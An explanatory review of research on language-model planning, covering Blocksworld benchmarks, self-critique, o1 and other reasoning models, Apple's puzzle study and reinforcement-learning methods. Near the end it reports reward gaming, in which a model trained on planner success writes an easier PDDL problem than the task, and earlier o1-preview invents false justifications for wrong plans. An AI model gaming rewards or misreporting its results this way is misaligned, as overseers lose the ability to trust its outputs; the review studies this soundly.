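In one printed run, blocks 5, 2, 1 and 4 start in a stack, listed from top to bottom, and block 3 is on the table. The goal is to have block 3 on block 2, block 2 on block 5, and block 1 on block 4. Gemini's first plan fails at the ninth action, which is to pick up block 2 while block 3 is on top of it. The critique correctly identifies the failed action but also wrongly claims that block 2 is not on the table. The second plan fails at the ninth action for a similar reason.

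The third plan reaches the goal in six actions but then includes a step to pick up block 1 from the table, when block 1 is already in place on block 4. The critique catches this error too. The plan it finally approves lifts block 1 off block 4 and puts it back, which is unnecessary but valid. So the checks can work even when the written states contain mistakes.

Gemini 1.5 Pro improved on every main set. Figures in brackets use a majority vote among five critiques, and the last column gives the score when VAL replaced the self-critique.

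| Problems | No critique | Self-critique | VAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% (89.3%) | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% (37.8%) | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder set | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-Grid, harder set | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

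On the smaller Blocksworld problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, gained a little on Logistics and nothing on Blocksworld.

On Mystery Blocksworld, Gemini reached only 37.3% even with VAL's feedback. Self-critique with voting did just as well, so the remaining failures come from writing plans rather than checking them.

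### Why the two findings differ

The wording of the critique prompt greatly affected the score. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the prompt one after another and measured the score after ten rounds on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks. Without critique, Gemini solved about 56%.

| Critique prompt | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Full instructions, solved critiques as examples, five votes | 84.6% |
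| The same with one vote | 79.7% |
| Without the example critiques | 79.5% |
| Also without the domain definition | 74.4% |
| Also without the three-step instructions | 64.0% |
| Only a request to verify the plan "as chain-of-thought" | 57.5% |

A general request for step-by-step checking was almost useless. The gain depended on telling the model to check each action and explaining how. These instructions resemble the progression proof from May 2024, which barely helped GPT-4 write plans. But checking a plan doesn't require choosing actions, so the same kind of reasoning suits a critic well.

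Bohnet and colleagues also tried the Arizona State group's prompt templates on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With problems in English and a verdict in a fixed format, self-critique raised the score only from 18.5% to 19.2%. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the critique raised the score to 29.7%. With the same templates and problems in PDDL, step-by-step critique raised the score from 39.2% to 65.0%. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the language the problems are written in, since PDDL gives each precondition in a form that a model can compare directly with the current state.

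The model probably matters too. GPT-4 gained nothing on Blocksworld when its critique included step-by-step reasoning, while Gemini improved even with the English templates. Running the original GPT-4 with the 2025 prompts would show how much of the difference comes from the model rather than the prompts.

These results contradict the general claim by Kambhampati and colleagues that language models can't verify plans and so can't improve by criticising themselves. The 2023 and 2024 findings still hold for GPT-4 with those prompts. But plain models from late 2024 could check most small plans when the prompt spelled out the procedure. That is hard to reconcile with the view that language models don't benefit from plans being easier to check than to generate.

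Self-critique still lacks the guarantee that a sound verifier gives. On the smaller Blocksworld problems, the final scores are close, at 89.3% with self-critique and 91.5% with VAL. However, VAL identifies the 8.5% of problems that remain unsolved. With self-critique, false approvals were the most common error, so many wrong plans are marked as correct. On problems with up to seven blocks, self-critique without voting scored 13 points below VAL.

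Bohnet and colleagues argue that a perfect verifier is unrealistic for most planning tasks, such as arranging holidays or meetings. This is a fair reason to want self-critique, but their method has succeeded mainly in domains with exact preconditions. There, VAL can already use the same PDDL file to check a plan without mistakes and with very little computation.

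## September 2024 to mid-2025: the first reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, which it had trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Users did not have to ask them to think step by step. Within about a week, Valmeekam and colleagues had run both models on PlanBench. With no example in the prompt, o1-preview solved 587 of the 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, or 97.8%. The best model without this kind of training had solved 62.6%.

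Its scores on the disguised problems were lower but more surprising, because no plain model had reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. A month later, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added 200 Logistics problems and a score for o1-mini on random strings. The prompts contained no example except where noted in the table.

| Problems | o1-preview | Average time | o1-mini | Average time |
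| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 97.8% | 40 s | 56.6% | 11 s |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 52.8% | 83 s | 19.1% | 36 s |
| Mystery Blocksworld, one example | 41.6% | 82 s | not tested | |
| Randomized Mystery Blocksworld | 37.3% | 111 s | 3.5% | 55 s |
| Logistics | 94% | 84 s | not tested | |
| Logistics with random names | 52% | 167 s | not tested | |

Fast Downward solved every problem in the table in well under a second. Later models have overtaken o1-preview. By November 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had compared DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 with the planner LAMA on competition domains in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*.

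### What had changed

The o1-mini scores are probably the best evidence that the new training did more than improve recall of familiar text. On ordinary Blocksworld, o1-mini solved 340 problems, slightly fewer than the 376 solved by LLaMA 3.1 405B, a plain model. On the disguised problems of Mystery Blocksworld, o1-mini solved 115 and LLaMA solved five. Earlier gains among plain models had been large on the ordinary problems but barely present on the disguised ones. If o1-mini had only been better at recalling familiar text, it should have done better on the ordinary problems too.

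The Arizona State group had called plain models approximate retrievers, but wrote that o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner". OpenAI kept o1's workings secret, so the group could only guess why it differed from plain models.

OpenAI's training data may have included the Mystery vocabulary, which had been public since 2022. The group made the random-string version to test this. o1-preview's score fell from 52.8% to 37.3%, which is consistent with a leak, but GPT-4's score had also fallen with random strings. The Logistics result is more helpful because the group had only just generated those random names, so o1-preview could not have seen them in training. It still solved 52% of the problems.

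In one printed answer to a Mystery problem, o1-preview listed the preconditions of each action, noted which earlier step had made each one true, and wrote out the facts that the action added and deleted, even though the prompt ended with an instruction to give only the actions. Researchers had put this kind of annotation into GPT-4's prompts by hand in 2023. The annotation gives some idea of how o1-preview worked, but OpenAI hid the reasoning that came before the answer, so it may only be an explanation of a plan that the model had found in some other way.

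Adding a solved example to the prompt cut the number of Mystery Blocksworld problems o1-preview solved from 317 to 247, a drop that would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Non-reasoning models had usually gained a little from an example on these problems. OpenAI advised keeping prompts for o1 "simple and direct", which is consistent with the result but doesn't explain it.

The comparison with older models isn't entirely even. Because o1-preview often ignored the required answer format, the group had GPT-4o mini translate its answers into PDDL before checking them. Plain models had to produce a format that PlanBench's templates could read, which may have made them fail some ordinary Blocksworld problems. This difference is unlikely to explain the gap between 317 and five solved problems on Mystery Blocksworld.

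### Larger problems

Problems in the 600-instance test set have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave o1-preview 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans took 20 to 40 actions. It solved 26 (23.63%), most of which needed fewer than 28 actions.

A constant error rate per action can't explain this fall. Even if the small problems averaged only four actions and the large ones 40, a model with a constant error rate that solved 97.8% of the small problems would solve about 80% of the large ones (0.978^10). So o1-preview must have made more errors per action when there were more blocks to keep track of.

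Two other differences could have contributed. The prompts for the large problems were in PDDL and those for the small ones in English. The group also noticed that hidden reasoning token counts levelled off on harder problems, and suspected that OpenAI had capped them in the preview version. A cap would have lowered the score especially on large problems.

One of o1-preview's printed answers is a failed plan that was close to a valid one. Six blocks start in a single stack, which from the bottom up is A, C, E, F, B, D. The goal is a stack of E, F, A, C, B, D, in the same bottom-up order. The first two actions move D to the table. The third lifts B off F, and the fourth tries to stack B on C, which is impossible because E is still on top of C. The fifth and sixth pick D up again and put it back on B. The goal includes B on C and D on B, so o1-preview seems to have tried to achieve those facts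 too early. The next 16 actions proceed as if B and D were on the table. Replacing the fourth, fifth and sixth actions with "put down B" gives a valid 20-action plan, and no shorter plan exists.

*On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024), by a group at the University of Texas, found a similar pattern at about the same time. It tested GPT-4, o1-mini and o1-preview in six planning domains, assessing whether their plans were feasible (able to reach the goal without breaking a rule) and optimal, and whether the models could generalize. On Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 40% of the problems, o1-mini 60% and o1-preview 100%. With only about ten problems per domain, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 70%, and the difference between the two o1 models could be luck.

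The Texas researchers found that o1-preview was relatively good at obeying constraints, but tracked the state less reliably as problems grew, particularly in tasks with several spatial dimensions. It generalized fairly well in Grippers, where robots carry balls between rooms. It did much worse in Termes, where robots build block structures and the wording of the actions hints less at their results. The researchers attributed the model's better state tracking to a "self-evaluation mechanism", which is plausible, but they couldn't see the hidden reasoning either.

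### Problems with no solution

A planner should also recognize when no plan exists. Plain models almost never did, and OpenAI had claimed progress on this when it launched o1. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks unsolvable by adding one goal fact to each. In one example, block C has to be on D while D is on C.

| Response to an impossible problem | Blocksworld | Randomized Mystery |
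| --- | --- | --- |
| States that no plan exists | 27% | 16% |
| Gives an empty plan | 19% | 5% |
| Gives a full plan, which must be wrong | 54% | 79% |

The group counted an empty plan as an error, since it is the right answer only when the goal already holds. This seems a bit strict, because the model had to trust the problem description and write only a plan. An empty answer may have been its way of reporting failure. But even if every empty plan counted as correct, o1-preview would still have missed more than half of the impossible problems.

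The model sometimes generated justifications for its wrong plans. One was that a goal fact should count as achieved because it had been true at some point during the plan, even though it was false at the end.

It also made the opposite mistake with disguised names, calling 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. It correctly identified only 16% of the impossible problems, so its verdict was almost no help in telling the two kinds apart. On ordinary Blocksworld it never called a solvable problem impossible, so its infrequent claims of impossibility there were reliable.

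### The price of an answer

OpenAI charged for the hidden reasoning as if it were ordinary output. Valmeekam and colleagues reported these costs for 100 problems:

| Model | Cost per 100 problems |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.02 |
| GPT-4o | $0.65 |
| GPT-4 | $1.80 |
| o1-mini | $3.69 |
| o1-preview | $42.12 |

Running the o1 models cost $1,897.55 in less than a week. Users could neither see the reasoning nor control its length, so the price of an answer was hard to predict. Fast Downward ran on a personal computer at almost no cost and averaged 0.265 seconds per problem, compared with about 40 seconds for o1-preview on the easiest set.

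At these prices, a cheap model allowed many attempts might match o1-preview. The journal version of the study, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), reported that other ways of using computation "can do just as well" at the same price. It also extended the tests to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek had published.

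The case study behind this claim, at least in the 2024 version, was about calendar scheduling. It compared o1-mini with GPT-4o mini in a loop with a verifier, at a similar total cost. Scheduling doesn't require the solver to track a state through a long series of actions, so the result might not carry over to Blocksworld.

Earlier experiments with repeated sampling allow a rough comparison of GPT-4 and o1-preview at similar prices. GPT-4 cost $1.80 per 100 problems, so 25 attempts at each problem would cost at most $45 per 100, slightly more than o1-preview. With VAL picking out the valid plans, GPT-4 solved 72% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 14% of Mystery ones within 25 attempts. A single answer from o1-preview was correct 97.8% and 52.8% of the time, respectively, without a verifier. Giving GPT-4 error messages from VAL would have narrowed the gap on ordinary problems but not on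 Mystery ones.

### A verifier for o1

Valmeekam and colleagues also put o1-preview into a loop with a sound verifier. They reported that its score on the larger Blocksworld problems rose from about 24% to 98.2%. The cost rose from $52.12 to $139.36, about 2.7 times as much.

This is a much bigger gain than GPT-4 got from VAL on Mystery Blocksworld, where the loop failed because GPT-4 almost never proposed a valid plan. Here the model could evidently produce valid plans. That fits the six-block example, in which a message about the fourth action would have identified the mistake.

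Extra attempts alone probably don't explain the gain. If each attempt had an independent 24% chance of success, reaching 98% would take up to 15 attempts per problem, and about four on average. The cost suggests an average of fewer than three, if every attempt cost about the same. This rough calculation suggests that the error messages helped.

The loop also gives o1-preview's plans the guarantee they otherwise lack, though anyone with the formal description it needs could simply run Fast Downward.

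### Apple's version of Blocksworld

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) brought the question of problem size to a much wider audience. The researchers, all at Apple, tested reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI on four puzzles that they could make steadily larger, including a version of Blocksworld. They reported that accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle.

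Apple's version differs from PlanBench's in a way that makes it harder. There is no open table, only three positions for stacks. The blocks start in two stacks in alphabetical order, the third position is empty, and the goal is one stack that alternates between blocks from the two. With four blocks, the puzzle looks like this, with each stack listed from the bottom up:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
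| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | A, B | C, D | empty |
| Goal | D, B, C, A | empty | empty |

If the final stack may stand anywhere on an open table, this takes four moves: D to the table, B onto D, C onto B and A onto C. Apple's version requires the stack to stand in position 1, which A and B occupy, and leaves only one free position, so the shortest solution takes seven moves. The method in the May 2024 universal-algorithm prompt, which spreads every block out on the table, can't be used.

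A simple method still works at any size. The solver moves everything except the bottom block from position 1 onto position 2, moves the bottom block to position 3, and brings the others back on top of it in their original order. The solver then builds the new stack in the empty position 1 by taking blocks alternately from positions 2 and 3. The whole method takes 2N − 1 moves for N blocks, which is 7 for four blocks and 59 for 30.

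Shojaee and colleagues put the collapse on this puzzle at about 30 blocks, but DeepSeek-R1 was already unreliable at four, where it solved the puzzle in 44.1% of its attempts. That is far below o1-preview's near-perfect score on PlanBench's small problems. The restriction to three positions may explain part of the gap, as may differences between the two models. The starting and goal stacks follow a fixed pattern, so each size has essentially one problem, and a score is how often a model solved it. A harder or easier arrangement of four blocks might have given a very different figure.

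The models also wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the size where accuracy collapsed they began to write less, despite having plenty of their token allowance left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit. The number of reasoning tokens o1-preview used had similarly levelled off, which the Arizona State group had attributed to a possible cap. A cap is a poor explanation for most of Apple's results, because the allowance was 64,000 tokens.

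### An algorithm in the prompt

Apple's researchers also tried giving the models a method in the prompt, much as Stechly and colleagues had done with plain models. They tested this on two of the other puzzles, not on their Blocksworld task. Accuracy did not improve and collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. They concluded that reasoning models have trouble even carrying out prescribed steps.

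The first puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a pile of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The prompt gave the standard recursive procedure, which determines every move. With n disks the solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, and the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Critics replied that the models had surely memorized this procedure, so repeating it in the prompt added nothing.

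Apple answered those critics with the second puzzle, Checker Jumping, whose solution models are less likely to have memorized. Red and blue checkers stand in a line with one gap between them and have to swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards. However, the pseudocode in the prompt is only a procedure for trying each legal move in turn and backtracking when stuck. A model that follows it still has to search, and the search grows quickly with the number of checkers. Like the progression proof in May 2024, the pseudocode shows which moves are allowed but not how to choose the right one.

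So only the Tower of Hanoi tests whether a model can carry out a known method. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first error typically came after about 40 or 50 moves. If the error rate were constant, such a model would finish the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model for which Apple gave the most detail, was nearly perfect on it. As with o1-preview on larger Blocksworld problems, errors became more frequent as the problem grew, even though the rule for choosing a move stayed the same.

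### The replies

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days and argued that the collapse came mainly from the design of the experiments. Lawsen wrote it largely with the AI model Claude Opus and later corrected some of the calculations.

Lawsen first argued that a full list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi with about 13 disks would exceed the models' output limits. He conceded that the models failed well before that point, but thought that they were choosing to stop. He cited an answer in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the list too long. When he asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he admitted that he had run too few trials for firm conclusions.

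Shojaee and colleagues answered in a revised version that the first wrong move came early in the list, long before length could be a problem. This seems right, since deciding to stop early would leave a list incomplete but would not make move 40 wrong. They also objected that writing a program shows only that the model knows the algorithm, which is easy to find online, not that it can follow it. Both sides have a point on this second objection, because they measured different abilities.

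The argument about length does not apply to Blocksworld. At Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, a 59-move solution for 30 blocks takes about 600 tokens, or 1% of the token allowance.

He also objected that the Blocksworld prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves, while the scoring program accepted any valid sequence. A model that followed the instructions would therefore attempt a much harder task than the one Apple was scoring. Apple's revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum" and still reports the collapse at 30 blocks. This answers the objection only if Apple obtained the scores with the new wording.

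Lawsen was clearly right about a third puzzle, River Crossing. Some of the larger problems had no solution, and Apple had marked the models as failing them. The revised version leaves those sizes out.

Other critics suggested that random sampling caused the failures, because a model that picks each word partly at random has many chances to pick a bad one in a long answer. Shojaee and colleagues therefore ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0. It did worse, collapsing on the Blocksworld task at four blocks instead of 30. This makes it unlikely that sampling caused the original failures, but the test isn't clean, because temperature 0 evidently damaged the model's reasoning in some other way. The model could no longer solve a seven-move puzzle.

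### New ability or longer reach?

By mid-2025 there were two main readings of these results. One was that training on long reasoning had given models an ability to plan that models without it lacked. The other was that models still failed in the same way, but on harder problems. Valmeekam and colleagues partly agreed with both, calling o1's performance a "quantum improvement" on the benchmark but writing that the gains were neither general nor robust.

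*Line Goes Up?* (2025) made a general case for scepticism about reasoning models. It described them as systems that generate many candidate solutions and use a learned rule of thumb to pick the most plausible. If they work this way, the essay argued, they imitate the results of reasoning without actually reasoning, and there is no clear reason to expect them to generalize better than plain models.

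The description of the mechanism was partly a guess, and the conclusion doesn't quite follow from it. A classical planner also generates candidates and uses rules of thumb to decide which to explore, and nobody concludes that it can't plan. It matters more whether the learned rule still works on problems that don't resemble the training text, which the disguised problems test directly. Without an example, GPT-4 lost more than 99% of its Blocksworld score when the names changed, and o1-preview lost 46%. This kind of failure had been the main evidence for retrieval, and it was much smaller in o1-preview, though a system that works only from the stated rules should lose far less than 46%.

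The evidence on problem size favours the sceptics more. The universal method for Blocksworld is the same for five blocks as for 20, yet o1-preview went from solving almost every problem to solving about a quarter as the problems got larger. But it scored 98.2% with a verifier, which is hard to reconcile with it having no method for the larger problems. It seems more likely that it had a workable method and carried it out less reliably as the number of blocks grew.

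How bad o1-preview's decline on 20-block problems looks depends on the standard of comparison. Compared with Fast Downward, any decline looks like a failure to understand the problem. People would presumably also make more mistakes if they had to list 40 moves in one go with nobody checking them, but PlanBench's human study covered only small problems, so there was no human score to compare with o1-preview's.

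## 2025 and 2026: how training on reasoning changes planning

Prompts that showed GPT-4 how to write out each action's preconditions and results hardly helped it on ordinary Blocksworld, but o1-preview wrote such steps without an example and did far better. OpenAI didn't explain how it trained o1, but other developers have described the general method, and researchers can study the internals of models with public weights, such as Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

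### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights (the numbers that determine what it writes), whereas prompting does not. During training, the model writes several answers to the same problem, each with its own reasoning. A checker gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then adjusts the weights to make responses with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely.

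Suppose a model writes eight answers to the three-block problem from the first section, and VAL accepts two. The average reward is 0.25. In a common version of the method, each text's "advantage" is its reward minus this average, which gives +0.75 for the two valid answers and −0.25 for the other six. The change in the weights is proportional to:

sum over all texts of (advantage of the text) × ∇ log π(text)

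Here π(text) is the probability that the model writes the text, and ∇ log π(text) is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. A negative advantage reverses the direction. Each update is small. PPO, a widely used algorithm, removes the incentive to go further once the probability of a piece of text has moved by a set amount, often 20%.

The reward applies to the whole text. If the individual steps aren't graded, a text with a false step and a correct plan gets the same reward as one with no mistakes.

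A worked example in a prompt shows the model one way to solve a problem, which it may or may not be able to carry out reliably. Reinforcement learning instead uses the model's own attempts as examples, and over thousands of problems it reinforces the habits that tend to lead that model to correct answers. These may include restating the current state or abandoning a bad start. The trainers need a way to check answers, but they don't need to know how to solve the problems. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B learned mainly from mathematics and programming, so much of their improvement in planning is probably a side effect.

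The method can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. If a model solves a problem 35% of the time, eight attempts have about a 97% chance of including at least one success. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, the chance is only about 8%. When all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* has scores that allow a rough comparison of prompting, imitation and reinforcement learning. Its main test used 300 Blocksworld puzzles with four blocks, in both ordinary words and PlanBench's Mystery vocabulary. Three of the models come from the same family and have 32 billion parameters each.

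| Model | Ordinary | Disguised | Average tokens, disguised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with a chain-of-thought prompt | 38% | 0% | 1,479 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81% | 8% | 8,500 |
| QwQ-32B | 96% | 35% | 16,186 |

DeepSeek made the second model by training a Qwen model to imitate reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1. This training clearly improved planning more than prompting did, and QwQ's reinforcement learning seems to have improved it further. The comparison with QwQ isn't well controlled, because the companies used different data and QwQ generated about twice as much text as the DeepSeek model.

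With a chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4.1, a plain model, solved 92% of the ordinary puzzles and 18% of the disguised ones, using fewer than 4,000 tokens on the latter. It beat the imitation-trained model on both sets. Long reasoning training helps a great deal with disguised names, but by 2025 it was no longer the only way to score well above zero on them.

### What happens to a disguised word

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a representation, for every token. At first, the representation of "attack" presumably reflects the word's ordinary meaning. But to solve a Mystery puzzle, the model has to treat the word as the action that picks up a block.

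The researchers measured whether this happens in QwQ-32B. They wrote 14 further vocabularies for the same puzzles, so that "pick up" was "attack" in one, "illuminate" in another and "whisper" in a third. At regular points in the reasoning, they averaged the representations of all recent mentions of each action. They then subtracted the average over all four actions to isolate what distinguishes each action from the others. If the model works out what the words mean in the puzzle, its representations of "attack" and "illuminate" should become more alike, although their everyday meanings are unrelated.

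The representations of matching actions grew more similar as the reasoning went on, levelling off at about 7,000 tokens, typically when QwQ stopped examining single actions and began to join them into plans. Non-matching actions stayed less similar. With the ordinary names, "pick up" also moved towards the shared representation during the reasoning, so the model wasn't merely translating the disguised names back into ordinary ones.

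When the researchers gave QwQ's reasoning texts to the base model, the version of Qwen from before the reasoning training, its representations changed in nearly the same way, only slightly more slowly. The ability to adapt therefore existed before reinforcement learning. *Fluid Representations* suggests that reinforcement learning made the model write texts long enough to use this ability.

This could partly explain why earlier prompts failed. With the chain-of-thought and AoT+ prompts, GPT-4's answers averaged a few hundred tokens at most, while QwQ's representations were still changing after several thousand. GPT-4 is a different model, so that number may not apply to it, but a short demonstration gives any model little text to adapt over.

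Adapting is not enough to solve the puzzle, since QwQ still failed on about two-thirds of the puzzles in the Mystery vocabulary. Its success also depended heavily on the choice of words:

| Vocabulary | QwQ-32B's score |
| --- | --- |
| Gardening ("plant", "harvest", "nurture", "prune") | 5% |
| "Open", "close", "connect", "disconnect" | 5% |
| Legal proceedings ("prosecute", "acquit", "testify", "appeal") | 14% |
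| Cooking ("chop", "serve", "season", "taste") | 27% |
| Invented words ("flixate", "grample") | 29% |
| PlanBench's Mystery words | 33% |
| "Illuminate", "silence", "distill", "divest" | 47% |
| Random strings ("tltezi", "jchntg") | 65% |

The researchers think that words with a coherent meaning of their own make the underlying structure harder to see. The results for gardening and legal words fit this explanation, but cooking words are equally coherent, and scores with them were about as high as with invented words.

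When the puzzle was written in random strings, QwQ identified it as Blocksworld, translated the terms and finished in about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for typical solutions in the other vocabularies. The researchers take this as a sign that some disguised version was in its training data, and they left the strings out of their analysis of representations. For o1-preview, random strings had been harder than the Mystery words.

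### Changing the representations by hand

Similar representations might be a by-product of good reasoning and not one of its causes. To test this, the researchers took representations from the 7,000-token point of 40 successful solutions and inserted them much earlier in attempts at 100 other puzzles. Between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, wherever an action or fact was mentioned, they replaced the current representation h in one layer with a mixture:

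h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v

where v is the inserted representation. They scaled the result back to h's original size and let QwQ continue writing.

Accuracy rose slightly. The average change was positive for all eight combinations of four layers and two kinds of inserted representation, one from the same vocabulary and one averaged over all vocabularies. Three of these gains were statistically significant, at 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Random numbers inserted at layer 20 had no clear effect. The largest gain on PlanBench's vocabulary was 11 points, from 33% to 44%, but this is the best result from several layers, so it probably overstates the method's benefit.

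Other checks also found small effects. Subtracting the adapted representations lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones. When the researchers replaced the actions' representations completely, the correct replacements worked better than shuffled ones. But QwQ kept reasonable accuracy even when a single representation replaced those of all the actions. In a smaller exploratory test, inserting the wrong action's representation in later layers helped about as much as inserting the right one.

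These results support the claim that the adapted meanings help QwQ plan, but the gains are far too small to explain the difference between QwQ and a plain model. The intervention was crude and covered only 1,000 tokens of a very long text, so the true contribution could well be larger.

### Training on checked steps

QwQ's training wasn't aimed at classical planning. In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) used a method they call PDDL-Instruct to train models specifically to write precondition checks. Prompting models to write these checks had barely helped.

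In the first phase, the model trains on correct and deliberately faulty plans, with explanations of why each action is or isn't allowed. In the second, it generates its own plans as a chain of state, action and next state, and VAL checks each step. One update then trains the model on the individual steps, and another trains it on whether the whole plan works. This cycle runs up to 10 or 15 times. In the final test, VAL marks the plans but the model gets no feedback.

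This is not the simple reinforcement learning described above, because the training signal also covers the intermediate steps. The results, on 100 test problems in each domain, were:

| Model and training | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 28% | 1% | 11% |
| First phase only | 78% | 32% | 23% |
| Second phase only | 72% | 17% | 45% |
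| Both phases | 94% | 64% | 79% |
| GPT-4, untrained | 35% | 3% | 6% |
| Both phases | 91% | 59% | 78% |

The training content closely resembles the progression proof in the May 2024 study. Verma and colleagues cite that study and reply that chain of thought can be used for planning after suitable training. Their scores support this claim, at least for problems like those in the test. Unlike the progression proof, training on many complete plans can also teach a model which action to choose.

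The Mystery score is hard to interpret because the paper describes the test domains as unseen but also reports splitting each domain's problems between training and testing. If the training problems included "attack" and "feast", the model would already have been familiar with those words. Testing it on a second set of disguised names, kept out of training, would show whether it had learned to work from the rules. The main results also combine problems of different sizes, so they don't show whether the skill extends beyond the sizes in training.

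The Llama results are stronger evidence than the GPT-4 results because it is unclear how the researchers applied two separate weight updates to GPT-4. OpenAI has not released that model's weights, and *Teaching LLMs to Plan* notes only that limited access constrained the GPT-4 experiments.

### Learning from failed branches

Correct solutions never show a model what to do after a mistake. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) tried to teach this with a method called Pyligent, which they tested on Qwen3-4B. The model first learns from correct plans. It then continues from various points in those plans, and VAL labels the results. For each failed branch, the model learns to output a backtrack command that gives the step to return to and the reason for the failure. Exploration starts near the end of a correct plan, where few steps remain, and gradually moves back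 to the start.

When the trained model gives the backtrack command during a test, software deletes the abandoned steps and leaves a short note about what went wrong. This prevents the model from repeating the same branch.

The untrained model solved no problems in this format. Training on correct plans alone raised the score to 29.4%, and the full method raised it to 50.4%. The abstract gives the difference as 13 points, but the detailed results show 21. The training plans had at most 16 actions, while the 2,740 test problems included some with plans of around 40 actions. Both trained versions did worse as plans grew longer, but the full method stayed ahead throughout.

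Little of this lead came from backtracking. About a quarter of the problems, nearly 700, were solved only by the full method, and backtracking contributed to just over 11% of these. Most of the gain must have come from making better moves in the first place, or from the extra training material. Backtracking mattered more on long problems. At 28 actions, it contributed to about half of the few successes.

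Blocksworld may be a poor test of the benefits of backtracking because every action can be undone by another, so no legal move makes the goal unreachable. Beresnev and colleagues also built a task in which the model crosses a hidden network with dead ends. On that task, a smaller model's success rate rose from 3.8% with correct paths alone to 76.5% with the full method.

They didn't test problems with disguised names, so it is unknown whether the model had learned a way of searching or had only become better at moving blocks.

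### Rewards from a planner

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, also used reinforcement learning, but they trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate English problems into PDDL. The planner Fast Downward then finds the plan, so high scores show that the model can describe planning problems, not that it can solve them.

One model plays three roles. As the Actor it writes the PDDL, as the Judge it estimates whether the planner will succeed, and as the Editor it makes up to five repairs using the planner's error messages. The rewards are:

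Actor's reward = b₀ + 0.3s

Editor's reward = b_T − 0.1T

Here b₀ is 1 if the planner solves the first version and 0 otherwise, s is the Judge's score between 0 and 1, and b_T is the result after T repairs. If two repairs fix the problem, the Editor's reward is 0.8. PPO updates both roles, and the Judge learns to predict whether the planner will succeed. The method uses no human-written PDDL.

A model can earn this reward by writing an easier problem than the one it was given, because the planner solves whatever problem the model writes down. For example, if the goal is A on B and B on C, a file that leaves out "A on B" may be solvable but wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared each solved file with the original task.

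| Method, averaged over four domains | Planner finds a plan | File also matches the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarding only the planner's success | 39.8% | 25.6% |
| Full method | 70.8% | 66.3% |

The full method solved 98% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 71% of the disguised Mystery ones. Without training, the same model and planner solved 80% and 32%, or 85% and 43% when the model could revise its files using the planner's messages. The comparison with revisions is fairer because the trained system also makes repairs during the test. On that comparison, training adds 13 percentage points on ordinary problems and 28 on Mystery ones.

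It isn't clear why the Judge should close the loophole. It is trained to predict the planner's verdict, so a perfect Judge would add nothing to that verdict. Zhang and colleagues found that in practice it gave lower scores to solvable files that misrepresented the task, which is helpful, but its training target doesn't explain why this happens. Two of their tables also conflict. The system without a Judge solves no Mystery problems in one table but solves 13% of them correctly in the other.

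The same four domains appear in training and testing, and the main results don't separate larger problems from smaller ones. The 71% therefore measures performance on a kind of disguise the model had seen in training, and the same may be true of PDDL-Instruct's 64%.

### Do the steps have to be right?

All of these methods improve scores by having a model write out steps before its final answer. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), the Arizona State group tested whether the model's success comes from those steps being correct and found evidence that it does not.

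The group trained models to find paths through mazes. The training text for each maze contained a record of A*, a standard search algorithm, working on that maze, followed by the path. Each line of the record has an exact meaning, so a program can check the reasoning as well as the answer. The models did better than models trained on the paths alone, but they often wrote an invalid record and then gave a correct path.

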